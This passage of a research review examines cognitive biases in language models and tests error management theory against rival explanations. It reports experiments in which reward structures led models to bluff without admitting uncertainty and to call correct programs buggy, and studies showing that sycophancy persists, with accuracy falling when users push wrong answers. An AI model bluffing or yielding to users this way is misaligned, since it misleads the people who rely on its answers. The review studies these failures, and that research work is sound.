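The researchers tested the rule in seven conditions, which also included logic problems and school mathematics. In the mathematics task, "I don't know" was always rewarded. No run above the threshold ended in collapse, which the researchers defined as giving the honest answer, at the last evaluation, in 20% or less of the cases that called for it. Runs just above the threshold first shifted towards bluffing, with honesty on the coding task falling almost to zero, and then recovered. Runs well below the threshold generally collapsed. Some just below it recovered, because practice raised p and so increased the reward for honest reports. To check this explanation, the researchers ran a control that rewarded honest reports at random, at the model's original success rate,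 so that getting better brought no extra reward. Every control run below the threshold collapsed.

They also recorded a forecast that each run on the harder logic problems at a ratio of 0.92 had a 4–13% chance of recovering within 160 steps. None of the three runs recovered. Because this prediction could have failed, it supports a cost-based account much more strongly than a correlation between finished models would. The models were small, with at most about four billion parameters, and the tasks had unusually clear rewards.

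The simple rule also did not predict some effects. When the reward for honest reports was three times what the rule required, both coding models called about half of the *correct* programs buggy. Bottman and Oblomkov attribute this to spillover, where an update that makes the answer "buggy" more likely on one program also makes it more likely on others. The threshold formula suggests another reason. With pr/b at 3, "buggy" has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of a bug is above one in three, so a model that could not tell correct programs from buggy ones should favor that answer.

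The order of training mattered too. On the harder logic problems, a model trained from the start at a ratio of 0.92 fell to between 4% and 15% honesty, and reached at most 47% by the end. When the researchers first trained the same model with a generous reward and then cut the ratio to 0.92, it stayed at least 67% honest, partly because the generous phase had raised its success rate. Still, knowing only the final rewards and the original model would not have been enough to predict which way it would lean.

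### Distorted beliefs or distorted choices

A model that guesses when wrong answers aren't penalized may still accurately estimate how likely it is to be wrong. McKay and Efferson drew this distinction between biased behavior and biased beliefs in people, and calibration seems a natural way to test for it in models. If tuning distorts a model's beliefs, its confidence should stop matching its accuracy.

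Calibration does get worse after some kinds of training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's results for GPT-4 as evidence that instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration even when accuracy improves. Nakkiran and colleagues separated the stages by comparing three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version tuned only on sample answers were better calibrated than a version that also went through DPO, which trains directly on preferences. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found a similar contrast between training on sample answers and GRPO, which left models overconfident. Training on sample answers uses the same loss as text prediction, so the training objective seems to matter more than whether a model is tuned at all.

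But these results don't show that beliefs changed. The researchers mostly measured confidence by how probable an answer was, or how often the model gave it. After reward training, that probability describes a choice, like the hiker's choice to jump back from every stick without believing each one is a snake. Because these rewards favour always giving the likelier answer, a model can look 100% confident whatever its own estimate of being right.

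Asking a model for its confidence gets closer to measuring what it believes. On Humanity's Last Exam, Wang and colleagues found that stated confidence differed from accuracy by 47 to 85 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence was 89%, which was off by 50 points. Stated beliefs can therefore be badly wrong too, but a reward that checks only the final answer does not score stated confidence, so its error costs give no reason to expect overconfidence rather than underconfidence. If raters prefer answers that sound sure, their preference would be a reason to expect overconfidence.

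Bottman and Oblomkov's logic problems provide the clearest case of a biased choice with an accurate belief. Before reinforcement learning, they fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal states, to detect whether a statement followed from the given facts. After training had taught the model to bluff, the probe could still read the right answer, so the rewards had changed the model's output without removing the information.

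A model's internal confidence can also affect its choices. Kumaran and colleagues added a pattern associated with high or low confidence to the internal states of Gemma 3 27B. The model abstained 66.5% of the time at the strongest low-confidence setting and 7% at the strongest high-confidence setting. About two-thirds of the effect came from a shift in confidence between the answers and the option to abstain, and about a quarter came from a change in how the model acted at a given level of confidence. A bias could arise in the model's confidence or in how it acts on that confidence, and the abstention rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

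A gap between belief and choice does not by itself indicate error management. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, 2026), GPT models chose between a bond that paid $3 and a stock that gained or lost $10. A good stock gained 75% of the time and a bad one 25%. If q is the probability that the stock is good, its average payoff is 10q − 5 dollars, which beats the bond only when q is above 80%. Starting from even odds, one gain raises q to 75% and a second raises it to 90%, so a model maximizing its average payoff should keep the bond after one gain and switch to the stock after two in a row.

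Before each choice, the models saw an unrelated image and described what it brought to mind. Positive images raised the share of stock choices by 16.8 percentage points compared with negative ones, while the models' estimates of q stayed close to the correct values. When Zheng asked for the estimate immediately after the image, though, the image shifted the estimate too. The images changed neither the payoffs nor the cost of a mistake, and they could push the choice in either direction. Error management theory predicts a lean towards the less costly error, so it doesn't explain this pattern.

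If the aim is accurate belief, the reward can score it. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this by averaging over many possible error costs. Suppose the model states a confidence c, and the scoring treats it as answering whenever c is above the threshold t. Let a right answer earn 1 − t and a wrong one lose t, which keeps the ratio that Kalai and colleagues proposed. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the reward is

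vc − c²/2 = ½[v − (c − v)²],

where v is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a true probability q of being right, the expected reward is qc − c²/2, which is highest when c equals q. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) uses the same combination of a point for correctness and a penalty for misplaced confidence.

A model cannot raise its average score by deliberately giving wrong answers with zero stated confidence, because such an answer scores zero, while an honest attempt scores q²/2 on average. The derivation also helps show when error costs should distort belief. A model trained under many different costs needs an accurate probability, because each cost calls for a different threshold. If there is only one cost, the model's confidence only has to fall on the correct side of a single threshold, and training does not correct it any further.

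## Which biases persist, grow, shrink or reverse in larger and newer models?

Developers change their training methods with each generation of models, so any biases that come from training should change too. An early study, *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023), suggested that some would soon disappear. It gave models trick questions that psychologists use to catch people answering on intuition. In a famous example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents.

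Intuitive mistakes became more common as earlier models grew, and GPT-3 often made them, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 mostly avoided them. The error rate can rise before it falls because a model needs some skill to make a human mistake. For example, a tiny model might get every question wrong but give the intuitive answer only 10% of the time, because it answers almost at random. A better model might get 80% wrong and give the intuitive answer 75% of the time, so it would be more accurate but look far more biased. A still better model would get nearly every question right and show almost no bias.

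### Preferences and beliefs

Later work found that not all biases follow this pattern. *Behavioral Economics of AI* compares 12 models released between 2022 and 2024, with a large, a smaller and an older model from each of the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. The researchers asked each model 16 questions from the psychology literature, repeating each question 100 times. Six questions are about what to choose (preferences), and ten are about what is true or likely (beliefs).

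One preference question gives the model $1,000 and offers either another $500 for certain or a 50% chance of another $1,000. A second version gives the model $2,000 and offers either a certain loss of $500 or a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both versions, the choice is between ending with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain sum in the first version and gamble in the second.

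As models became newer or larger, their answers grew more human-like on preferences and more rational on beliefs. The Claude and Gemini families show this most clearly:

| Questions with mostly this kind of answer | Older model | Newer, smaller model | Newer, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: human-like, out of six on preferences | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Gemini: rational, out of ten on beliefs | 2 | 5 | 10 |

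Across all four families, the newer large models were 27 percentage points more likely than the older ones to give the human-like answer on preferences, and 41 points more likely to give the rational answer on beliefs. Larger models also gave the rational answer on beliefs 24 points more often than smaller ones. On preferences, they gave the rational answer 33 points less often, but the rise in human-like answers was not statistically significant.

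These results depend on very few questions. A model usually gave the same answer nearly every time, so the repetitions added little information. The preference questions also disagree with one another, as the share of human-like answers from the four large models shows:

| Preference bias | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling to avoid a loss but not for a gain | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
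| Loss aversion | 0% | 66% | 88% | 0% |
| Overweighting small probabilities | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Judging a choice apart from one's wider finances | 81% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Avoiding unknown odds (ambiguity aversion) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Extra impatience for immediate rewards | 0% | 100% | 100% | 93% |

A different set of six questions could have produced a different trend. The comparison by size also treats GPT-4o as the small version of GPT-4, even though OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size and GPT-4o scored higher than GPT-4 on a standard test of knowledge. The two Llama 3 models allow a better comparison of size because they have similar designs and training data.

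A forecasting task provides better evidence about beliefs, because it used simulated data that no model could have seen in training. In each series, the next value was a fraction ρ of the current one plus random noise. If ρ is 0.2 and the current value is 50, the best forecast is 10, but someone who thinks ρ is 0.6 would forecast 30. People tend to overestimate ρ in this way, expecting high values to stay high. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash did too, especially when ρ was low, while the three larger models forecast the next value almost correctly. But the larger models showed the bias when forecasting five steps ahead. A more detailed description of the process also made their forecasts more biased, although it has no such effect on people.

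In an investment task, the researchers found weaker support for the trend in preferences. They showed six models charts of 1,000 stocks and tested whether the models, like people, invested more when the most eye-catching price movements were gains. Larger models shifted toward the human pattern, but the smaller GPT and Gemini models had leaned slightly the other way, and their larger versions only came close to zero on the main measure (−0.002 and −0.008). Only Claude's larger model had a positive coefficient (0.017).

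### Anchoring and framing in newer models

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, found almost no human-like biases in seven newer models. These were GPT-5.1 and three pairs of models, one pair each from Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, with reasoning used in only one model of each pair. Kraishan took 30 items from the Malberg battery, five for each of six biases, and collected ten answers to every version of each item, in 12,350 calls total.

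The score is the shift in the average answer from the control prompts to the treatment prompts, divided by the length of the scale. A shift from 40% to 70% scores 0.30, whereas the original formula from Malberg and colleagues gives 0.60 if the anchor is 90%. The sizes of the scores therefore can't be compared with theirs, but the signs should agree.

| Bias | Average score | p-value, adjusted for six tests | Result |
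|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | 0.037 | Human direction |
| Framing | −0.336 | 0.010 | Reversed |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | 0.256 | Reversal not established |
| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | 0.227 | Reversal not established |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | 0.197 | Reversal not established |
| Availability | −0.035 | 0.256 | No clear effect |

Escalation of commitment is the tendency to invest more in a failing project because of what one has already invested. Loss aversion has the largest average score but the widest uncertainty range (−0.91 to 0.03), because the size of the shift varies across its five items.

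Five items are too few to establish reversals of this kind. If each item were equally likely to lean either way, all five would lean the same way one time in 16, or about 6%, so even perfect agreement would miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Every model also answered the same items, so one oddly worded item could push all seven models the same way. The choice of items alone could therefore explain why all seven leaned against the human direction on loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation, although Kraishan argues that it would not.

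The reversals might also come from the scoring. For most biases, Malberg and colleagues set the reference points to zero, so their formula subtracts the treatment answer from the control answer. Kraishan's formula subtracts the control answer from the treatment answer, and both multiply the result by the battery's direction setting, k. If an answer falls from 7 to 4 on a scale from 0 to 10 and k is 1, the original score is 3/7, or 0.43, and Kraishan's is −0.30. For anchoring, the two formulas agree in sign if the reference point is a high anchor. Carrying k over unchanged could therefore leave anchoring positive and turn the other biases negative, much as in the table. Kraishan states that positive scores always mean the human direction, so the calculation may already correct for this. Rescoring the published data with the original formula would show whether the scoring caused the reversals.

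The study mainly tested whether more reasoning reduces bias, and it found no sign that it does. Reasoning models had slightly higher absolute scores than their matched counterparts, by 0.031, but the difference could easily be chance. No model's absolute score reliably fell as it reasoned for longer.

However, the experiment varied the amount of reasoning less than Kraishan intended. Kraishan limited reasoning to 0, 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens, the pieces of words that models process. At the three higher limits, Claude used 437 to 620 tokens on average, and GPT-5.1 used about 117 at each limit. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 used more than 1,000 even with a limit of zero, so Kraishan excluded those runs. The results provide little evidence about models that reason at much greater length.

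### What the 39.5% figure measures

Knipper and colleagues report that models with more than 32 billion parameters can reduce bias "in 39.5% of cases". That figure matches the difference between the highest and lowest average rates of biased answers among their 45 models, 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 17.8% for o4-mini. If it was calculated that way, it does not measure the effect of size, because the two models come from different developers, only o4-mini is a reasoning model, and OpenAI has not published its size.

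The Qwen2.5 family allows a fairer comparison, because its models come from one developer and one generation. The table gives the share of biased answers by model size, in billions of parameters:

| Bias | 0.5 | 7 | 32 | 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | 36% | 20% | 5% | 2% |
| Anchoring | 44% | 42% | 28% | 24% |
| Framing | 70% | 64% | 40% | 44% |
| Prospect theory | 59% | 38% | 34% | 37% |
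| Representativeness | 57% | 53% | 60% | 60% |
| Average of all eight biases | 57% | 39% | 31% | 31% |

Average bias fell by 27 points as models grew to 32 billion parameters, then stopped falling. Part of the early drop probably occurred because the models guessed less. Representativeness bias did not shrink, but some of the answers scored as biased on that test may be sound inferences. Across all the models, size explained 12% of the variation in framing scores, 2% in anchoring and less than 1% in representativeness.

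Reasoning training had a large effect on framing bias. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, gave biased answers to 18% of the framing questions, compared with 40% for Qwen2.5-32B. Whether a model was trained to reason explained more than a fifth of the variation in framing scores, but less than 4% for any other bias.

The two framing tests differ, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Kraishan's. In a typical question from Knipper and colleagues, the model chooses between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. The second surgeon loses 17% of patients, so the question has a right answer that the model can find by reasoning through a few steps. The battery Kraishan used scores the shift in a model's judgment between two versions of a question, and neither version has a right answer to calculate.

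### Ordering stock

Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) report in *Large Language Newsvendor* that a more capable model can be more biased. They tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on a standard problem in which a shop orders stock before knowing demand. Each unit sells for 12 francs, and unsold units are worthless. Demand is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300.

Another unit is worth ordering if its chance of selling is greater than its cost divided by its price. That ratio is the decision threshold from error management theory, with an unsold unit as the false alarm and a lost sale as the miss. If a unit costs 3 francs, the threshold is 25% and the best order is 225 units. If it costs 9 francs, the threshold is 75% and the best order is 75 units. The models played 15 rounds at a time and received the demand and profit figures after each round. The human figures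 come from an earlier experiment.

| | Average order at a cost of 3 | Average order at a cost of 9 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best order | 225 | 75 | 150 |
| People | 177 | 134 | 43 |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 | 7 |
| Llama | 148 | 158 | −11 |

People order too close to the average demand of 150, but they order less when stock is expensive. The models hardly responded to the cost. At a cost of 9, a shop that always ordered 175 units would lose about 84 francs a round, while one that ordered 134 would earn about 46 and one that ordered 75 would earn about 114.

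Liu and colleagues describe a "paradox of intelligence", in which GPT-4, the most sophisticated of the three models, was the least rational. The results in the table don't clearly support this. GPT-4 came closest to the best order when stock was cheap and was furthest from it when stock was expensive, because it ordered slightly more than the other models in both cases. Its written reasoning is better evidence of overthinking. In CUHK Business School's *Does smarter AI generate more human errors?*, Chen says that GPT-4 would work out the best quantity and then choose a different one to manage risk, even when every possible order was profitable. The article also reports, without figures, Chen's view that biases persist in newer models, though not always for the same reasons.

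### Disguised probability problems

Improvements on belief questions are hard to interpret if the answers were in the models' training data. To reduce this problem, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) wrote or reworded 20 probability problems in which intuition misleads people, and added 50 ordinary textbook exercises. Their paper, *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, reported results in June 2026 for eight pairs of models with and without explicit reasoning, including versions of ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1.

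The models averaged 96% accuracy on the ordinary textbook exercises but 59% on the counterintuitive ones. The best model, ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning, scored 84% on the counterintuitive exercises, where reasoning generally helped much more than on the textbook ones. The models solved most classic paradoxes almost perfectly in their usual form, but accuracy fell by more than 20% on average when a new story disguised the same problem. Some models still recognized the original paradox, so the true effect of familiarity may be larger.

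One problem is a variant of the Monty Hall puzzle, a game-show problem in which the contestant should switch doors. In the variant, three doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a valuable sheep, and the contestant wants the valuable sheep. The host, who can't tell the sheep apart, opens one of the other doors to reveal a sheep, and it is the ordinary one. If the contestant's door hides the valuable sheep, the host was certain to reveal the ordinary one. If it hides the car, the host had a 50% chance of doing so. The contestant's door is therefore twice as likely to hide the valuable sheep as the car, so the contestant should stay, but several models gave the standard answer, "switch".

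These mistakes differ from GPT-3's intuitive errors. People who first see the original Monty Hall puzzle usually think switching makes no difference, so a model that wrongly says "switch" is following the published solution instead of human intuition. The study measured only accuracy, so it can't show how many of the other errors were human-like.

Avena and colleagues also found that sycophancy persists in these models. A wrong answer suggested by the user reduced accuracy by 11% relative to its original level, or by 7% when the researchers added a faulty argument. Accuracy fell by 34% when the argument was a mistake that another model had made. The effect appeared in every model, and explicit reasoning did not clearly protect against it.

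### Attempts to remove biases

A prompt might remove a bias that persists in newer models. *Behavioral Economics of AI* found that telling models to think of themselves as rational investors who maximize expected utility increased rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on preferences and 3.3 points on beliefs. Adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility did not help. Adding a summary of prospect theory, with an instruction to avoid the mistakes it describes, reduced rational answers by about 29 points and increased human-like ones by about 20. The summary may have revealed which answers people give, which would fit Bose's finding that naming a framing experiment can produce a framing effect.

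More specific instructions have had mixed results. Kraishan asked models to restate every number in the prompt before answering, which reduced anchoring on all five items, but only by about a tenth. Knipper and colleagues found that more detailed prompts reduced biased answers from 28% to 13% for availability, but increased them from 33% to as much as 48% for overattribution, the tendency to explain behaviour by character instead of circumstances.

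*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in three models from 2024. A debiasing instruction greatly reduced the models' tendency to choose the first option in opinion surveys, but slightly worsened judgment biases such as anchoring.

They then tried changing two of the models from the inside, a technique called activation steering. They compared a model's internal states when a prompt encouraged a bias and when it discouraged the same bias. The average difference gives a direction, v. While the model answered new questions, they replaced each internal state h with

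h′ = h − αv,

where α sets the strength of the change. This reduced biased answers by 26–32%. But random directions worked almost as well, with the learned ones achieving only 1.6% more, and a direction learned from one group of biases worked about as well on the others. Most of the reduction therefore seems to come from disturbing the model, not from removing a particular bias. Steering against judgment biases also lowered Qwen2.5-72B's scores on other benchmarks by 19 points, although Llama 3.3 70B lost less than one point.

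### Why the studies disagree about preferences

*Behavioral Economics of AI* found that preferences became more human-like in newer models, whereas Kraishan found that framing effects reversed, and loss aversion tended toward reversal, in models that are newer still. One possible explanation is that the trend changed after 2024. Kraishan suggests that heavy preference tuning could have pushed models past neutrality. But *Behavioral Economics of AI* proposes that training on human feedback (RLHF) makes preferences *more* human-like, so the same kind of training would have to explain opposite trends. Neither study varied the training, and all 12 of the older models had gone through RLHF, so it is hard to attribute the differences among them to that stage.

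A simpler explanation may be that *Behavioral Economics of AI* used well-known questions close to their original wording. Textbooks usually report what most people chose on preference questions, but explain the correct answer on belief questions. A model that reproduced this literature more accurately would therefore seem more human on preferences and more rational on beliefs, even if its general habits had not changed. The harmful effect of the prospect theory summary and the drop in accuracy on disguised paradoxes both fit this explanation. Kraishan's workplace scenarios are less familiar, so a model has less to recall.

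Recall can't explain all of these results, because the larger models also did better on forecasts from simulated data, and Sun and colleagues found human-like shifts in newly written shopping choices. Framing effects also leaned in the human direction in the experiment by Zhang, Cui and colleagues, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Whatever caused Kraishan's result, framing effects are therefore unlikely to have reversed in newer models generally.

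The studies disagree partly because they can score the same behaviour differently. Kraishan suggests that a model that simply maximized its average payoff would show the lean against loss aversion. *Behavioral Economics of AI* would classify such choices as rational, but they would count as a reversal under a signed score. It would classify a model that always gambled on the $1,000 and $2,000 questions as neither rational nor human-like, even though the model's choices would be consistent.

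Testing both groups of models on both sets of questions would separate these explanations. If the trend changed after 2024, the newer models should look less human on the classic questions too. If the tasks explain the difference, each model should look more human on the classic questions than on the workplace scenarios. Disguised versions of the six preference questions would then show how much of the difference comes from recall.

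### Trends by bias

None of the studies behind this table tested models released after June 2026.

| Bias | Change in larger or newer models | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Intuitive errors on trick questions | Increased in early models, then nearly disappeared | Good for familiar questions, but disguised problems still caused many errors in early 2026 |
| Conjunction and gambler's fallacies | Absent from all four large models of 2023–2024 | Moderate, with one well-known question for each |
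| Expecting high or low values to last | Shrinks with size for the next value, but remains for longer forecasts | Moderate, with new data but only three pairs of models |
| Availability | Shrinks with size and is close to zero in newer models | Moderate, though guessing may exaggerate the fall |
| Anchoring | Persists in the human direction and may weaken with size | Good that it persists, weak on size |
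| Framing, where arithmetic gives the answer | Shrinks with size and with reasoning training | Moderate |
| Framing, where no answer is correct | Human-like on some tests and reversed on another | Disputed, because the reversal may depend on the items or scoring |
| Loss aversion | Human-like in two of four large models, opposite in newer ones | Weak |
| Ambiguity aversion | Present in all four large models of 2023–2024 | Weak, with one question |
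| Confirmation bias and escalation of commitment | Lean against the human direction in newer models | Weak, with five items each |
| Representativeness | No clear change with size | Weak, because the standard is questionable |
| Ordering close to average demand | Stronger than in people when stock is expensive | Weak on any trend, with three older models |
| Sycophancy | Still present in early 2026 | Good that it persists, but no measured trend |
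| Omission bias | Stronger than in people in chat models of 2024 | No measured trend |

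## Does error management theory explain the pattern better than its rivals?

Anchoring has persisted in newer models, while many errors about probability have faded. Chat models favour inaction more than people do, and one study found reversed framing effects. Error management theory (EMT) might explain this mixture, but no published study appears to test it by name on language models. Acerbi and Stubbersfield used its reasoning to explain why ChatGPT kept threats when it retold stories, and several experiments use its threshold formula. Most of the evidence for and against the theory has to come from work done for other purposes.

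### An indirect claim and a direct claim

The theory could apply to a model in two ways. The indirect claim is that evolution gave people biases towards the cheaper error, people wrote text that contains those biases, and models learned them without ever facing the costs. The direct claim is that a model's own training penalizes one error more than the other, and that this creates, removes or reverses a bias. The two claims make different predictions:

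| | Indirect claim | Direct claim |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | The base model has the bias, and keeps it unless tuning suppresses it | The bias lasts only while training penalizes the errors unequally |
| Larger models | The bias approaches its strength in the text and does not fade with size alone | The threshold stays put, but the bias causes fewer mistakes because fewer cases are uncertain |
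| Reversal | None, unless people write differently from how they behave | Expected when training penalizes the error that was cheap for people |

Suppose a miss was nine times as harmful as a false alarm for human ancestors, so people act on any probability above 10%. A reward that penalizes false alarms nine times as heavily as misses would reverse this bias, giving a model a threshold of 90%. When the probability is between 10% and 90%, people would act and the model would not.

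For models, the indirect claim makes almost the same predictions as plain copying of text, because copying is its last step. It also offers a reason why the text leans one way, but the evidence for that reason has to come from people, and it is mixed. Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, used a mathematical model and an experiment to compare three causes of harmful choices: how harmful each error is today, biases that evolved in response to how harmful errors were for our ancestors, and copying the most common choice. Present-day harms changed choices as expected, with more of the less harmful errors and fewer of the more harmful ones. In the mathematical model, an evolved bias could distort beliefs, but unless it was strong, beliefs often evolved in the correct direction anyway. Many evolved biases may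 therefore be too weak to leave much trace in what people write.

Optimism ought to be a good place to look for the indirect claim, since Haselton and Nettle count it among the biases that the theory explains. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked 16 models for the probability of a good outcome, such as passing an exam, and separately for the probability of the matching bad one. Their score is

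P(success) − (100 − P(failure)),

and they call a positive score optimistic. Fourteen models had positive scores, and only Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had negative ones.

But this score does not measure optimism, because it is the sum of the two probabilities minus 100 and stays the same if they are swapped. A model that puts success at 70% and failure at 40% scores +10, as does one that puts success at 40% and failure at 70%. A model that always put success at 90% and failure at 10% when the chances were even would be optimistic, yet it would score zero. The result shows that most models overrate whichever outcome the question mentions, an inconsistency that EMT does not predict.

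### When training puts a cost on beliefs

The direct claim has better evidence, because researchers can set the penalties for errors. In the experiments on guessing and bluffing described earlier, the reward applied to the model's answers, and at least one bluffing model still held the right answer internally. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) instead studied penalties that apply to the stated probability. They trained image classifiers, not language models, to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, using a loss that weighted pneumonia cases 99 times as heavily as other cases.

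Suppose an X-ray has a true probability q of showing pneumonia, and the loss multiplies the penalty for pneumonia cases by w. If the classifier states a probability p, its average loss is

L(p) = −wq ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p),

which is lowest at

p = wq / (wq + 1 − q).

With w at 99, a true probability of 1% becomes a stated 50%, and 10% becomes 92%. Unequal penalties for errors can therefore produce a biased belief, in McKay and Efferson's sense, as well as a biased choice. Ordinary text prediction has no such weights, so this reason to expect distorted beliefs applies only to systems trained with them.

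The distorted belief also hurt performance. Autor and colleagues trained a second classifier with equal weights, then adjusted its predictions for the 99-to-1 weights. Its weighted loss was lower than the first classifier's in every run and at every stage of training. They found the same advantage in a second task, sorting everyday images.

Their explanation is that the weights weaken the incentive to learn. Suppose half of a group of patients have a 30% chance of pneumonia and the other half 60%. With equal weights, learning to tell the two halves apart reduces the average loss by 6.7%. With 99-to-1 weights, the best predictions for the two halves are 97.7% and 99.3%, and telling them apart reduces the loss by only 3.5%. This is a problem for the claim that biased beliefs are useful, and it supports McKay and Efferson's view that an accurate belief with a cautious threshold is better unless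 something rules it out.

The closest work to a test of EMT on language models is *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, by Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026). They asked six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families for the probability of an event, such as a student dropping out, in each of 200 cases drawn from medicine, finance and other fields. In a fresh conversation, they presented the same case and asked the model to choose between acting and holding back. They used five pairs of error costs, which gave correct thresholds for acting that ranged from 9% to 91%. The paper takes its formula for the threshold from decision theory, but EMT uses the same one.

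When the models answered without written reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their choices contradicted the probability they had just stated. Their stated probabilities also shifted once they saw the costs, by the equivalent of 16 to 24 percentage points after adjusting for random variation. A further test replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence of similar length. Without written reasoning, the models identified which cost was missing, if any, in only 11% to 43% of cases. Their choices therefore did not come from a reliable comparison of the two costs.

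The more ambitious version of EMT requires beliefs to shift with the stakes, and the theory predicts the direction of the shift. The stated probability of a dropout should rise when missing one is the worse error, and fall when giving needless help is. Yamin and colleagues measured only the size of the shift, but their design includes both a 10-to-1 and a 1-to-10 cost ratio for every case, so checking which ratio produces the higher stated probability would be an easy test.

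They also trained each model on worked decisions that combined its own earlier probability with the choice that followed from it. This reduced the shift in beliefs to between 2 and 12 points for models trained to answer directly, and made choices more consistent in fields not covered in training. The improvement carried over less well to unfamiliar ways of describing the payoffs. Small models can evidently learn to weigh error costs, but they don't do it well before this training.

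### Rivals that start from the training data

The simplest rival explanation is that models reproduce the patterns in their training text. *Large Language Models are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (2024) argues that a model trained to predict human language must approximate whatever underlies that language. This includes grammar and a rough grasp of physics, but also stereotypes and the habit of treating misinformation as fact. The prediction loss does not distinguish between them. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) adds that frequent words receive more updates in training, which could make a model favour them more than their frequency warrants. On this account, a bias should appear in the base model and vary with the corpus, and the explanation does not need to refer to the costs of different errors.

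A second rival explanation is that models become more capable. A model that can calculate an answer has less need for a hint, as the earlier example of belief bias showed, so biases should shrink on questions with a right answer. This explanation gives no reason to expect biases to shrink where nothing can be calculated, as in a choice that depends on taste.

Two more rival explanations concern tuning. Models may learn the preferences of their raters, as they seem to with sycophancy, or tuning may overcorrect a human bias and reverse it, as Kraishan suggests for framing. Together, these explanations can fit almost any change after tuning, because a stronger bias can be attributed to the raters' preferences and a reversed one to overcorrection. Neither explains much until someone measures what the raters preferred.

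Cho and Koshiyama's comparison of base and chat models shows that knowing a model was tuned predicts little without such details. Chat tuning lowered the study's score in all five pairs of Qwen models, by 6 to 16 points, and raised it in all four pairs of Llama models, by 15 to 41 points. Two of the Llama base models gave usable answers only about 60% of the time, so the exact sizes of the changes are uncertain. Still, if tuning generally tended to correct or overcorrect, it would not push the two families in opposite directions.

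### Resource-rational analysis

Another rival also considers the consequences of errors, but adds the time and computing power that thinking takes. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) proposes to explain human thought as the best use of these limited resources. Infinitely many mechanisms could produce the same behaviour, which is a problem for every theory of bias. To narrow them down, Lieder and Griffiths first specify the task and the limits, then derive the best strategy within those limits and compare it with what people do.

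Anchoring is their best-developed case. *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder et al., 2017) models a person who starts from the anchor, adjusts the estimate step by step, and stops when another step would take more effort than the reduction in error is worth. A simplified example shows why some bias should remain. Suppose the anchor is 40 points from the right answer, each step halves the remaining distance, and each point of error carries a penalty of 1. If each step takes 2 units of effort, measured on the same scale as the penalty, the best choice is to take four steps and stop 2.5 points short. If each step takes 8 units, the best choice is to take two steps and stop 10 points short. If the penalty then rises to 4 per point, the best choice is again to take four steps and stop 2.5 points short.

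*Burn-in, Bias, and the Rationality of Anchoring* (Lieder et al.) obtains the same pattern from a standard sampling algorithm, whose early samples stay close to its starting value. In two experiments by Lieder, Griffiths and Huys, people adjusted less from an anchor when taking time was penalized heavily and more when errors were penalized heavily, whether they had generated the anchor themselves or received it.

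Resource-rational analysis explains why high and low anchors pull estimates in opposite directions, which EMT cannot. In EMT, bias depends on which of two errors does more harm, whereas in resource-rational analysis it depends on the harm from error relative to the effort of further thought, so adjustment stops early and leaves the estimate on the anchor's side of the correct answer. Resource-rational analysis also adds a constraint that McKay and Efferson found missing from EMT, which makes perfectly accurate beliefs impractical. The two theories could therefore be combined, with limited computation making some error unavoidable and the unequal harm of different errors determining its direction.

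It is less clear that the explanation carries over to language models. A network does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each word, so stopping early is most plausible as an explanation for a reasoning model, which can vary in how much it writes. If the explanation holds, such a model should anchor less when it reasons for longer. Kraishan found no reliable reduction in bias with longer reasoning, although the models in that study did not reason for very long.

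Another part of Lieder and colleagues' account fits language models better. In ordinary conversation, someone who asks whether a quantity is above or below a number has usually picked a relevant number, so it is sensible to treat it as a clue. The clue should matter less to anyone who already knows the answer, and experiments on people mostly support this. Bose's anchoring results for gpt-oss-120B, described earlier, follow the same pattern. But *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) cautions that similar behaviour does not show that the underlying process is the same.

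### Metacognitive myopia

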